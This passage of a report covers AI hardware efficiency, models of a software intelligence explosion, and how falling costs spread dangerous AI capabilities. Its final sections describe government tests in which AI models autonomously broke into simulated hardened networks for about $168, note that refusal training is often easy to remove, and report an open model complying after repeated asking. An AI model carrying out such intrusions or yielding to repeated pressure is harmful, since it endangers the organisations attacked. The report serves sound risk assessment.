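Cost may be a bigger obstacle than energy. Electricity accounts for only about an eighth of the price of renting an H100, so a chip that used no power would still not save money if the rest of its rental price were 20% higher. DeBole and colleagues calculate that gpt-oss-120b would need 440 NorthPole cards in 28 servers, while the same model ran on one Apple chip in *Intelligence per Watt*. Expensive but efficient hardware makes more sense where companies can't get enough electricity, because power then limits how much AI they can sell.

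Researchers disagree about which approach deserves the most effort. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026) argues that industry has neglected useful ideas from neuroscience, such as sparse connections between neurons, and calls for long-term research. Lightmatter objects that neuromorphic and analog chips often lack flexibility and don't work well with existing algorithms. Lightmatter sells a competing technology, but the Loihi 2 experiment supports its point, because Abreu and colleagues had to choose a weaker model to suit the chip.

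Specialists in optical computing are divided too. *Prospects of photonic computing for artificial intelligence* (Zhou and Dong, 2026) describes a choice between building larger optical multipliers and keeping a whole network in optical form. Lightmatter's processor, an optical multiplier, can run existing models but has to convert signals constantly. Microsoft's machine is closer to the second option and avoids most conversions, but it needs models that work by settling into a stable state.

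Companies' choices suggest which technologies will arrive first. Lightmatter now concentrates on using light to connect chips, because moving data would still take energy even if computation took none. According to its *Building What Comes Next*, the company showed four racks of production hardware in 2025, including its optical connection products. Nvidia sells the Groq 3 LPX, an inference accelerator designed to work alongside Rubin. Groq's designs keep weights in memory on the chip and calculate digitally, as NorthPole does.

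By 2030, data centers will probably adopt optical connections and digital chips with more memory close to the arithmetic units. Analog chips could be used in small devices, or as add-ons that hold a model's fixed weights while a GPU handles attention. Cutting the energy needed to run a frontier model a hundredfold would require several of these technologies to succeed together, because no single one reduces all the main uses of energy. That is unlikely by 2030, because the most advanced analog prototypes as of late 2026 hold only millions of weights.

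## Whether rising efficiency speeds up takeoff

Rising efficiency would probably speed up AI progress once AI systems do most AI research, but it's unclear whether the acceleration could sustain itself. That depends on how many times efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. If it doubles more than once, progress keeps accelerating. Central estimates in published studies run from about 0.8 to 4 doublings, but most of them omit or underweight the computing power that researchers need for experiments. Fully correcting for that could bring most of the estimates below 1.

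### The feedback loop

Suppose a company has enough chips to run 10,000 AI researchers, each as good as a human one, and these researchers find a way to run the same model with half the computation. The company can then run 20,000 of them on the same chips and electricity, and the larger group looks for the next efficiency gain, which will be harder to find because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first.

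Economists describe the balance between these two effects with one number, the returns to research:

returns = doublings of efficiency ÷ doublings of cumulative research effort

Cumulative effort is the total research so far, for example in researcher-years. Say the total stands at 10,000 researcher-years when the company starts. Its 10,000 AI researchers double that in a year. If returns are exactly 1, efficiency also doubles, and 20,000 researchers then need another year for the next 20,000 researcher-years. If returns are 2, efficiency quadruples, and 40,000 researchers finish the next step in six months. If returns are 0.5, efficiency rises only 1.4-fold and the next step takes 1.4 years. (For simplicity, the workforce here grows only at the end of each step.)

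When returns stay above 1 on a fixed stock of chips, the result is a software intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* uses "software" broadly to include more efficient algorithms, better training data, better research management and entirely new approaches to AI.

Most technologies don't behave this way. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. AI could be an exception because better AI can itself supply that effort. The loop doesn't need better chips, so the hardware limits that Cannell infers from the brain don't rule it out.

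### Capability and efficiency

Counting researchers in this way treats quality and quantity as interchangeable. Tadepalli, of the research institute GovAI, objects that enough first-year computer science students would then be as good as Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model instead divides AI research into many tasks and tracks two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is its output per unit of computing power on those tasks. Doing a task better also counts as efficiency, because the model assumes that, within a single task, better work is interchangeable with work that uses less computing power.

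A company can only partly make up for slow progress on one task by doing more of another. Research output therefore has two ceilings:

output ≤ human researchers + AI researchers

output ≤ human researchers ÷ (share of tasks only humans can do)^2.56

If a company has 1,000 human researchers and chips that can do the work of another 1,000, improving capability alone can never raise its output above that of 2,000 researchers, because it has to spread the same chips over more tasks. If only efficiency improves and AI can do half the tasks, output can't exceed that of about 5,900 researchers, however efficient AI becomes, because people still have to do the other half. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, that limit rises to about 367,000. Progress can keep accelerating only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough.

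The exponent of 2.56 is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.61), where 0.61 represents how easily one task can substitute for another. Nobody has estimated this value for AI research, so Tadepalli borrowed it from an Epoch AI model of the wider economy.

### The two ratios

Each kind of progress has its own returns, and both must exceed 1:

efficiency returns = efficiency growth ÷ research growth

capability returns = capability growth ÷ (0.39 × research growth)

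Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows by 0.92 a year in natural logarithms, or 2.5-fold, and that research effort, measured by staff numbers at frontier developers since late 2022, grows by 0.86, or 2.4-fold. Efficiency returns are therefore 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07. Each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the factor of 2 that would keep progress at a constant rate.

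Capability is harder to measure because no public list shows which research tasks AI can do. Tadepalli uses time horizons from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and estimates that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the research work that still needed people. This gives capability returns of 3.45, well above the threshold.

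This second estimate relies on little data. The 60% figure comes from the lengths of METR's tasks, and only 15 tasks in the sample took people more than four hours. The tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much real research lacks. But capability returns could fall by two thirds and still exceed 1, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle.

Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of the uncertain inputs to test how much they matter. Efficiency and capability returns both exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. Efficiency returns alone fell short of 1 in 37%, capability returns alone in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. The median capability returns were only 2.01.

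The 49% is the share of input combinations that meet the model's conditions when each input varies over a range that Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence. It is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because different ranges would give a different share and the simulation doesn't include the chance that the model itself is wrong.

The simulation is more useful for identifying which input is most important to measure. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

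### How fragile the 1.07 is

Small changes in how Tadepalli counts efficiency or research effort move the result to either side of the threshold. The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to the price trend that Gundlach and colleagues measured for open-weight models, and the rest is split evenly between two estimates for language model training and one for image recognition. The table shows the results for other inputs that Tadepalli considers.

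| Change to the calculation | Efficiency growth | Research growth | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.86 | 1.07 |
| Use only prices of open-weight models | 1.17 | 0.86 | 1.36 |
| Use only training gains that don't depend on scale | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| Count computing power for experiments as research effort | 0.92 | 1.15 | 0.80 |
| Count research staff across the whole sector | 0.92 | 0.21 | 4.4 |

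The third row would matter a lot if it were right. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the gains in training efficiency since 2012 depended on larger training runs, and on a fixed stock of chips the runs can't keep growing. But other evidence suggests that progress at a fixed level has been much faster than 0.09. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms reduced the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, which is almost exactly Tadepalli's baseline.

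The last row relies on AI companies' own staff numbers, which leave out the research they draw on from universities and from each other. If the total research effort behind the gains grew more slowly than the companies' staff, each doubling of it achieved more than the row implies, and the true returns are higher.

### Other estimates

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimated the same quantity for older kinds of software. Their best data, from the chess program Stockfish, give returns of 0.83. The 90% intervals for other fields are very wide: 0.82 to 2.42 for computer vision, 0.46 to 3.67 for reinforcement learning, and 0.25 to 3.10 for linear programming, a method of optimization. Only SAT solvers, which are programs for logic problems, have an interval entirely above 1, at 1.28 to 6.90.

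Erdil and colleagues also warn that simply dividing the growth of output by the growth of input probably greatly overstated the returns in chess. Tadepalli's 1.07 comes from the same kind of division. The bias might be smaller in other fields, but 1.07 is so close to the threshold that even a small bias could mean the true value is below it.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) measured research effort by the number of published papers and estimated higher returns for language models than for computer vision. They consider the data weak, partly because language researchers borrow ideas from other fields. For instance, the transformer uses a type of connection between layers inspired by computer vision.

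*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) started from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and adjusted it in five steps.

| Adjustment | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|
| Efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
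| Researchers can no longer look for easy gains at new scales | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before AI can automate research | 1.2 |

The final figure is close to Tadepalli's, but that isn't strong confirmation. The upward adjustments nearly triple the estimate, the downward ones more than cancel them, and several of the adjustments are little more than informed guesses. The doubling in the first step, for example, is a compromise between small machine learning experiments and studies of human productivity. When Davidson and Houlden left out gains in capability and counted only the cost of running AI, they got returns of about 1 to 2.

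Tadepalli compares these results with those in a 2025 paper by Eth and Davidson, which estimated returns by dividing the growth of software efficiency in several fields by the growth of research inputs.

| Source | Basis | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
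| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields of software | none given | 1–4 |

Most of the central estimates exceed 1, but they aren't independent. Three of the rows rely at least partly on computer vision, and the same few researchers produced much of the underlying data.

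### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need computing power to test ideas by training models. If the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold while the stock of chips stays fixed, each has a thousandth as much computing power for experiments. Tadepalli's model includes only the computing power that runs the AI researchers and omits what their experiments use, though Tadepalli describes experiments as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

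Ho and Whitfill estimate that AI companies spend about two thirds of their research money on computing power and one third on people. In a standard economic model, cheaper AI labor would affect only the third spent on people, so the returns should fall to a third. With this correction, their estimate for language models would drop from 1.89 to 0.63, and all their estimates would be below 1.

Davidson and Houlden reduced their estimate for the same reason, but only by a quarter, from 4 to 3. They argue that the most useful experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Companies have more computing power every year, but their largest runs have grown too, so the number of such experiments they can run has hardly changed. Past progress therefore didn't depend on running more of them. With Ho and Whitfill's correction, and every other step unchanged, Davidson and Houlden's final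 estimate would be about 0.5 instead of 1.2.

Evidence on how far labor can replace experiments is contradictory. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between 2014 and 2024, as computing power became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies respond to such a change by shifting their spending heavily toward computing power, then labor and computing power can probably replace each other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 0 if a company needs the inputs in fixed proportions and above 1 if it can easily swap them.

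Whitfill and Wu estimated 2.58 when they counted total computing power for research, but −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0, when they counted the number of experiments near the size of the largest models. Although each operation became cheaper, models grew so much that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive.

If the elasticity is 2.58, an explosion is possible with high enough returns, but if it is near 0, extra AI researchers would achieve almost nothing without extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu can't tell which model is right. They had 27 data points, and they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the estimate of −0.10 could be badly wrong.

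Davidson and Houlden's defence also has a drawback. If near-frontier experiments are what matter, the more natural choice is Whitfill and Wu's second model, in which extra labor helps least.

A shortage of experiments could still leave room for a large acceleration. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a formula that combines labor and computing power. (Forethought is the research organization that also published Davidson and Houlden's paper.) If the two start with equal weight, an unlimited supply of AI labor multiplies the pace of research by at most:

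maximum speed-up = 0.5^(1/ρ)

Here ρ is negative, and the further it is below zero, the harder it is to substitute labor and experiments for each other. The maximum acceleration is about thirtyfold at ρ = −0.2, fourfold at −0.5, and twofold at −1. A thirtyfold acceleration would be dramatic, while a twofold one might look like an unusually good year. Epoch AI said it knew of no good estimate for ρ.

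### Falling returns and historical data

Tadepalli's model assumes that returns stay constant however advanced AI becomes. They can't, because no algorithm could run a human-level researcher on a pocket calculator. Davidson and Houlden instead assume that returns fall steadily, reaching zero when software is as efficient as it can be.

Davidson and Houlden guess that this limit lies 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the first AI that can automate AI research. Of these, 2 to 6 would make AI training as efficient as human learning (see the section on the brain). The other 4 to 10 come from possible improvements on human learning. For example, brains may have far too little data for their size, and people spend only part of the day studying anything relevant to their work. Davidson and Houlden multiplied guesses about such factors, one of which spans four orders of magnitude, and they acknowledge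 that the total exceeds any efficiency gain they know of. The efficiency of training a GPT-2-level model rose by only about two orders of magnitude in three years.

Using historical data creates other problems. The number of researchers, the computing power for experiments and the size of training runs grew together, so it's hard to tell which caused the gains. If larger computers made the discoveries possible, dividing the gains by staff growth overstates how much the added staff contributed. Ho and Whitfill add that economists designed this kind of model for economies where inputs grow a few percent a year, whereas an explosion would multiply them by orders of magnitude within a few years. In the model, infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes, but real experiments take time to run.

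They would be less confident in an explosion if most progress turned out to come from better data. Patel and Han found that newer datasets produced most of the gains in their experiments, which is some evidence that it does. This isn't decisive, because AI systems can also generate and filter data.

Tadepalli's model could also underestimate the speed of takeoff. In the model, AI never automates the last research tasks, and superhuman judgment about which ideas to pursue counts only as greater efficiency. An AI that was much better than people at choosing experiments might need far fewer of them.

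Ho and Whitfill recommend experiments to settle some of these disputes. A company could randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and see who finds better algorithms. It could also test how often a discovery from a small training run works in a large one. These experiments would help more than another model based on the same data, but only companies that can afford frontier training runs could do the most informative ones.

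### What AI has contributed so far

AI systems have already made AI more efficient. Whitfill and Wu cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent based on language models. In 2025, it found algorithms that cut a language model's training time by 1%. At Tadepalli's baseline rate, the field makes a 1% gain about every four days, so AlphaEvolve's discovery did little to speed up progress by itself, though it was an early sign that the feedback loop exists.

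More recent evidence covers whole research teams, with Anthropic and OpenAI both reporting in 2026 that AI was speeding up their internal research. Tadepalli notes that developers' reports are hard to compare because they use different statistics. Anthropic has sorted its work on models into 378 task categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but it published only totals. An engineer who writes code faster also doesn't necessarily find better algorithms faster.

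Cunningham and colleagues used reports of this kind to estimate how strong the loop is today. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their calculation, progress would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Since coding agents appeared, each point has raised it by about 9%. Over ten points, gains of 9% per point would compound to a 2.4-fold rise in productivity, compared with a fourfold rise at 15%.

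The feedback therefore isn't strong enough yet, though Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that it's getting stronger. Their figure, which they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, is compatible with Tadepalli's results because it describes the present, when people still do much of the research. Tadepalli asks what would eventually happen if capability and efficiency kept improving at recent rates.

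### A fast takeoff without an explosion

Returns determine whether progress speeds up or slows down over time, but not how fast it starts. Davidson and Houlden simulate a company whose AI replaces every human researcher with 30 copies that each think 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much labor, but they estimate that software progress would initially be only 2 to 32 times as fast as in recent years, with a median of 8. Chips for experiments would be scarce, and researchers working at the same time would duplicate some of each other's work.

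After that, each doubling of software takes longer or shorter than the previous one by this factor:

2^(0.3 × (1/returns − 1))

With returns of 1.2, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the one before. With returns of 2.5, each doubling takes 12% less, so the pace doubles after five or six doublings.

Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months. This rate is faster than other estimates of efficiency growth because it also includes gains in capability. An eightfold speed-up would shorten the doubling time to 11 days. They think there's about a 60% chance that software alone would then produce more than three years' worth of recent AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' worth. They warn against putting much faith in the exact numbers.

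Most of the speed comes from the initial jump to eight times the old pace. In the model, three years of overall progress means 24 doublings of software, which take about ten months with every parameter at its median. Returns fall below 1 in less than three months, and the pace never gets more than 17% faster than it was just after the jump. If the pace had stayed at eight times the old rate, the same progress would have taken nine months.

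Whether returns are slightly above or below 1 therefore matters less for takeoff speed than the debate suggests. A company that automated its research could make several years of progress in one year even if the acceleration then died out. The acceleration would continue over many doublings only if returns were well above 1 and software were far from its limits.

### Electricity as a limit

A software feedback loop needs no extra electricity, because the same chips draw about the same power however many AI researchers they run. Electricity does affect how many chips a company can run when the loop begins and whether it can add more for experiments.

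Davidson and Houlden give an example of a company that can perform 10^21 FLOP per second. If an AI researcher needs 10^15 FLOP per second, the central estimate for the brain, the company can run a million of them. On H100 systems, at the training efficiency Patel and Nishball calculated, each researcher would need 3.4 kilowatts, and all of them together would need 3.4 GW, twice the planned capacity of Meta's 1.7 GW site. After eight doublings of software efficiency, the company could get the same work with the same chips for about 13 watts per researcher, less than a brain uses.

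People who expect a lack of electricity to slow AI down point to long waits for grid connections, gas turbines and chips. Shortages of this kind are behind the IEA's forecast of slower growth in data centers. Cunningham and colleagues also list electricity, along with capital and general economic growth, among the things that could limit computing power and therefore algorithmic progress.

Epoch AI counters that power is a small share of the cost of AI, so companies can pay for more expensive sources. Doubling the price of electricity would add only about an eighth to the cost of renting an H100. A company that would otherwise leave its chips idle should be willing to pay much more than the normal price for power. The rapid growth of the largest data centers also suggests that limited power hasn't yet stopped the richest developers from expanding.

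Both views can be right over different periods. A high price can attract more gas turbines, batteries or solar panels over several years, but it can't get a power station built in a few months. If takeoff is gradual, companies can probably buy most of the power they need. If software doubles every 11 days, the loop will run mainly on the chips and power that exist when it starts.

### When efficiency replaces new power plants

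Greater efficiency can replace new power plants when electricity is the scarce input and demand grows more slowly than efficiency. By the estimate given earlier, the energy the best open-weight models need for an answer of a given quality falls about fivefold a year. A company that doubled its output of such answers over a year could therefore use 60% less power, but one that increased its output tenfold would need twice as much power as before.

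This doesn't work for companies that always want the most capable model. They use the savings to do more with the power they have, then look for more power.

The kind of efficiency that improves also matters. Better cooling helps when power is scarce. A data center that lowered its PUE from the industry average of 1.56 to Google's 1.09 could run 43% more equipment on the same grid connection. If chips were scarce instead, better cooling would add no computing power. Software that needs less chip time helps in both cases, so it matters most for takeoff.

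### Feedback through better chips

AI could also speed up its own progress by designing better chips, but this loop would be slower than improving software. A company can install new software on all its chips almost at once, while new chips have to be designed, tested, manufactured and installed, and at first make up only a small share of the chips the company has.

Suppose a new generation of chips takes two years, half of it for design. If AI made design instantaneous, each generation would still take a year, so progress would only be twice as fast. To go faster, AI would also have to speed up factories and construction, which depend on machines and materials as well as ideas. Chips also have less room to improve than software. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the CMOS limit is 207 times the efficiency of an H100, or fewer than eight doublings, while Davidson and Houlden's median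 estimate for software is 44 doublings.

Chips have one advantage over software, however, because having more of them lets researchers run more experiments. Cunningham and colleagues describe a wider loop in which AI raises economic output and companies spend some of the gains on computing power and data. If AI researchers can't make much progress without more experiments, the speed of takeoff will depend on this slower loop, and therefore on how quickly companies can build factories, data centers and power supplies. If the experiments they already have are enough, several years of progress could arrive before anyone finished building a new power plant.

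## How rising efficiency spreads dangerous capabilities

When the cost of an AI capability falls, more groups can afford it. The best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed models in general ability and four to seven months behind in carrying out cyberattacks. In November 2026, breaking into a hardened test network with a closed model typically cost $168, and an open model might match the closed one some time in 2027. Biological weapons differ because some of the relevant AI tools have never needed much computation and many of the obstacles are in the laboratory. Energy requirements do little to limit attackers in either case.

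### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown set out a simple model of how capabilities spread in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. In it, a system's performance depends on how much its developer spends on training computation:

performance = f(spending)

The function f combines the number of operations a dollar buys with the performance an algorithm achieves with those operations. Both improve over time, so a fixed level of performance gets cheaper (the access effect) and a fixed budget buys more performance (the performance effect).

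Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. By then a student could afford to train one, but a company spending $1,000 could train a better one.

Suppose a dangerous capability appears above a certain level of performance. The largest developer reaches that level first. As efficiency improves, a mid-sized company can reach it, and eventually an individual can too. By then the largest developer may have found a second, more dangerous capability. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time between a capability's discovery and its wider spread a "critical period", which governments and companies can use to prepare.

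The leader can lose its advantage if performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so better methods no longer help the leader, and everyone else catches up.

The basic model assumes that budgets stay constant, that all developers know the same methods, and that each can use only the models it trains itself. The first two assumptions make the leader's advantage look smaller than it is. Leading companies have raised their spending much faster than others, and they now keep their methods secret. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but published almost none of these details for GPT-4. The third makes the spread of capabilities look slower than it is, since people can also download models, pay to use them or steal them.

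### How long a smaller developer has to wait

Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a fixed result about 2.7-fold a year, by the estimate of Ho and colleagues described earlier. The average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year between 2023 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. Together, these trends cut the cost of a fixed result by a factor of 2.7 × 1.49, or about 4, each year. A smaller developer can then match the leader's present level after this many years:

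wait = ln(leader's budget ÷ smaller budget) ÷ ln(yearly fall in cost)

A developer with 1% of the leader's budget would wait about 3.3 years (ln 100 ÷ ln 4). At the rental prices used earlier, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $100 million, so a group with $1 million could repeat it after that wait.

| Change to the example | Yearly fall in cost | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0-fold | 3.3 years |
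| Chips improve 30% a year, as in earlier sections | 3.5-fold | 3.7 years |
| Algorithms improve 1.8-fold a year | 2.7-fold | 4.7 years |
| Algorithms improve 6.3-fold a year | 9.4-fold | 2.1 years |
| Smaller developer has 10% of the leader's budget | 4.0-fold | 1.7 years |
| Smaller developer has 0.1% of the leader's budget | 4.0-fold | 5.0 years |

The two rows for algorithms use the ends of Ho and colleagues' confidence interval. The 49% figure for chips is higher than the 30% used earlier, partly because it covers a short period when buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Before mid-2024, performance per dollar was rising only 6% a year.

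The leader keeps advancing in the meantime, so if both budgets stay constant, the smaller developer stays 3.3 years behind. If the leader's budget grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent trends, while the smaller developer's stays constant, the lag grows by about eight months every year. The smaller developer would then need another four years to match a capability that the leader reaches a year from now.

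### How copying shortens the wait

A developer that is behind can save computation by copying the leader's methods. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several companies released their own within months. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model, R1, with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, perhaps a tenth of what o1 took, though the figure for o1 is close to a guess.

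Copying favours smaller developers less than these cases suggest. Leading companies also read open research and hire people from universities and rivals. A copier has to work out which methods matter and train its own model, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime.

Distillation helps followers more than leaders, because followers can learn from a model the leader has already paid for. It also takes little data. Epoch AI notes that developers can distil R1 with about 4 billion tokens and that the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. It roughly estimates that distillation lets a developer get close to the leader's broad abilities with several times less computation, but probably not ten times less.

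The savings can be much larger for a narrow skill. In one comparison, distilling R1 into smaller models cut the computation needed severalfold on hard science questions and by several orders of magnitude on a set of mathematics problems. Someone who wants a model for a single harmful purpose may not care whether it is good at anything else.

But distillation preserves less of the original model's capability as the smaller model shrinks. R1, which activates 37 billion parameters, answered 71.5% of GPQA-Diamond questions correctly. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters answered 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion answered 33.8%. The leader can also keep its best model private, or sell it only to customers it trusts, which leaves rivals with less to learn from.

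In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. (Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, makes the GLM models, which are among the best with open weights.) By the formula for the wait, a tenfold difference in budget implies a wait of about 20 months. If distillation reduces the cost a further three- to fivefold, the wait falls to 6–10 months, only a little longer than the lags researchers now measure. The inputs are rough, so the close match is partly luck, but it suggests that open developers don't need an unusual research advantage to stay as close as they are.

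Publishing weights has the largest effect on how quickly dangerous capabilities spread. Once a developer releases a model's weights, nobody else has to train it, so how long others wait for the capability depends on the first capable company willing to publish. Theft of the weights could have the same effect. Companies often change their minds about publishing. Meta's chief executive argued for open models in 2024, but the company later moved towards closed ones, then said it would "eventually" offer open versions. Baidu moved from closed models to open ones after DeepSeek's success.

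### How far behind open models are

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, published its first estimate of the cyber gap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open models with older closed ones that performed about as well. The table also includes Epoch AI's estimate for general ability and its estimate for cyber, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

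| What the test covered | Best open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, many benchmarks (Epoch AI) | Several, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| 70 short cyber tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Long attacks on simulated networks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
| Epoch AI's index of cyber ability (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so open models seem to have caught up somewhat. Barry's estimate is for a newer model and is at the upper end of AISI's range, but the tests differ too much to show whether the gap has started to widen again.

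A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability, because the best models improve so fast. One measure of cyber ability is the length of the tasks a model completes 80% of the time, based on how long a human expert would need for them. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of four to seven months means the best closed models can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as those open models can handle.

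Direct comparisons also show a wide gap. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. One benchmark in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) requires the model to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). CAISI also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model on cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

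### Why everyday questions are a poor guide

Evidence from ordinary use suggests much faster diffusion. In the yearly comparison from *Intelligence per Watt* described earlier, the best small model running on a personal machine could handle 23.2% of chat and reasoning questions in 2023 and 71.3% in 2025. These figures don't establish that home computers can now do most of what frontier models do.

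For chats, though, "handle" meant that a judging model rated the answer at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, which is an open-weight model, not one of the best closed ones. For the other questions, it meant answering correctly, whether or not a frontier model could. *Intelligence per Watt* found that the best local model nearly matched the best closed model on chats, but trailed it by about 7 percentage points on a broad knowledge test and 16 on graduate-level questions. Progress on reasoning was also slowest for the hardest problems.

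For many everyday requests, such as a polite email or a recipe, a small model's answer may already be as good as the user needs, so a better model would add little. In an attack on a network, greater capability can keep helping until the attacker gets in.

Attacks also consist of many steps. In a 32-step attack, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes the whole attack 52% of the time, while a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes it only 3% of the time. Real agents can retry failed steps, so the difference is usually smaller, but a modest gap on single questions can still become very large over a long task.

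Tests of agents on a home machine fit this pattern. On an Apple M4 Max, the strongest open model tested completed 37.5% of 80 terminal tasks and 14.2% of 165 general-assistant tasks. The same model scored only about two points higher on a server with eight H100s, so its low scores were not mainly due to the home machine.

Testing an AI on everyday questions can also understate how dangerous it is. A small program that predicts how a virus binds to human cells would fail every chat test, but it might help someone design a weapon.

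### What it costs to break into a network

AISI tests AI models' attack skills on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which requires a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

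AISI then took five months to build a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke into it without human help. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the times and costs.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
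|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The newer model cut the cost by a factor of 2.6. Both Astra models cost $10 to $11 an hour, so nearly all of the saving came from finishing sooner. The fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were watching the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Someone using the public version would have to get past the safeguards, and staff at a real company might notice the intrusion. AISI still thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical", a rating for models that could, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

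The $168 covers only the cost of using the model. OpenAI spent far more to create it and can refuse to serve customers who misuse it. An attacker could download an open-weight model with the same skill without paying for its training, and no company could cut off access to it.

### When an open model might match it

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If open models stay four to seven months behind, one of them would match it between March and June 2027, or somewhat earlier if the lag is counted from the launch of GPT-6 Astra.

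Open models could well take longer to catch up. AISI warns that its estimate of the lag doesn't show whether they will repeat the jumps that closed models made in April 2026. On The Last Ones, the easier range, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled. It was the best open model AISI had tested as of July, three months after a closed model had finished the range.

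Developers might also limit their models' dangerous skills. In October 2026, Moonshot said it had reduced the hacking ability of its new Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Other people could try to train the missing ability back into the model. That is probably harder than removing a model's training to refuse harmful requests, which AISI says is often easy. But other companies don't have to do the same as Moonshot, and safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task but complied after AISI asked again a few times.

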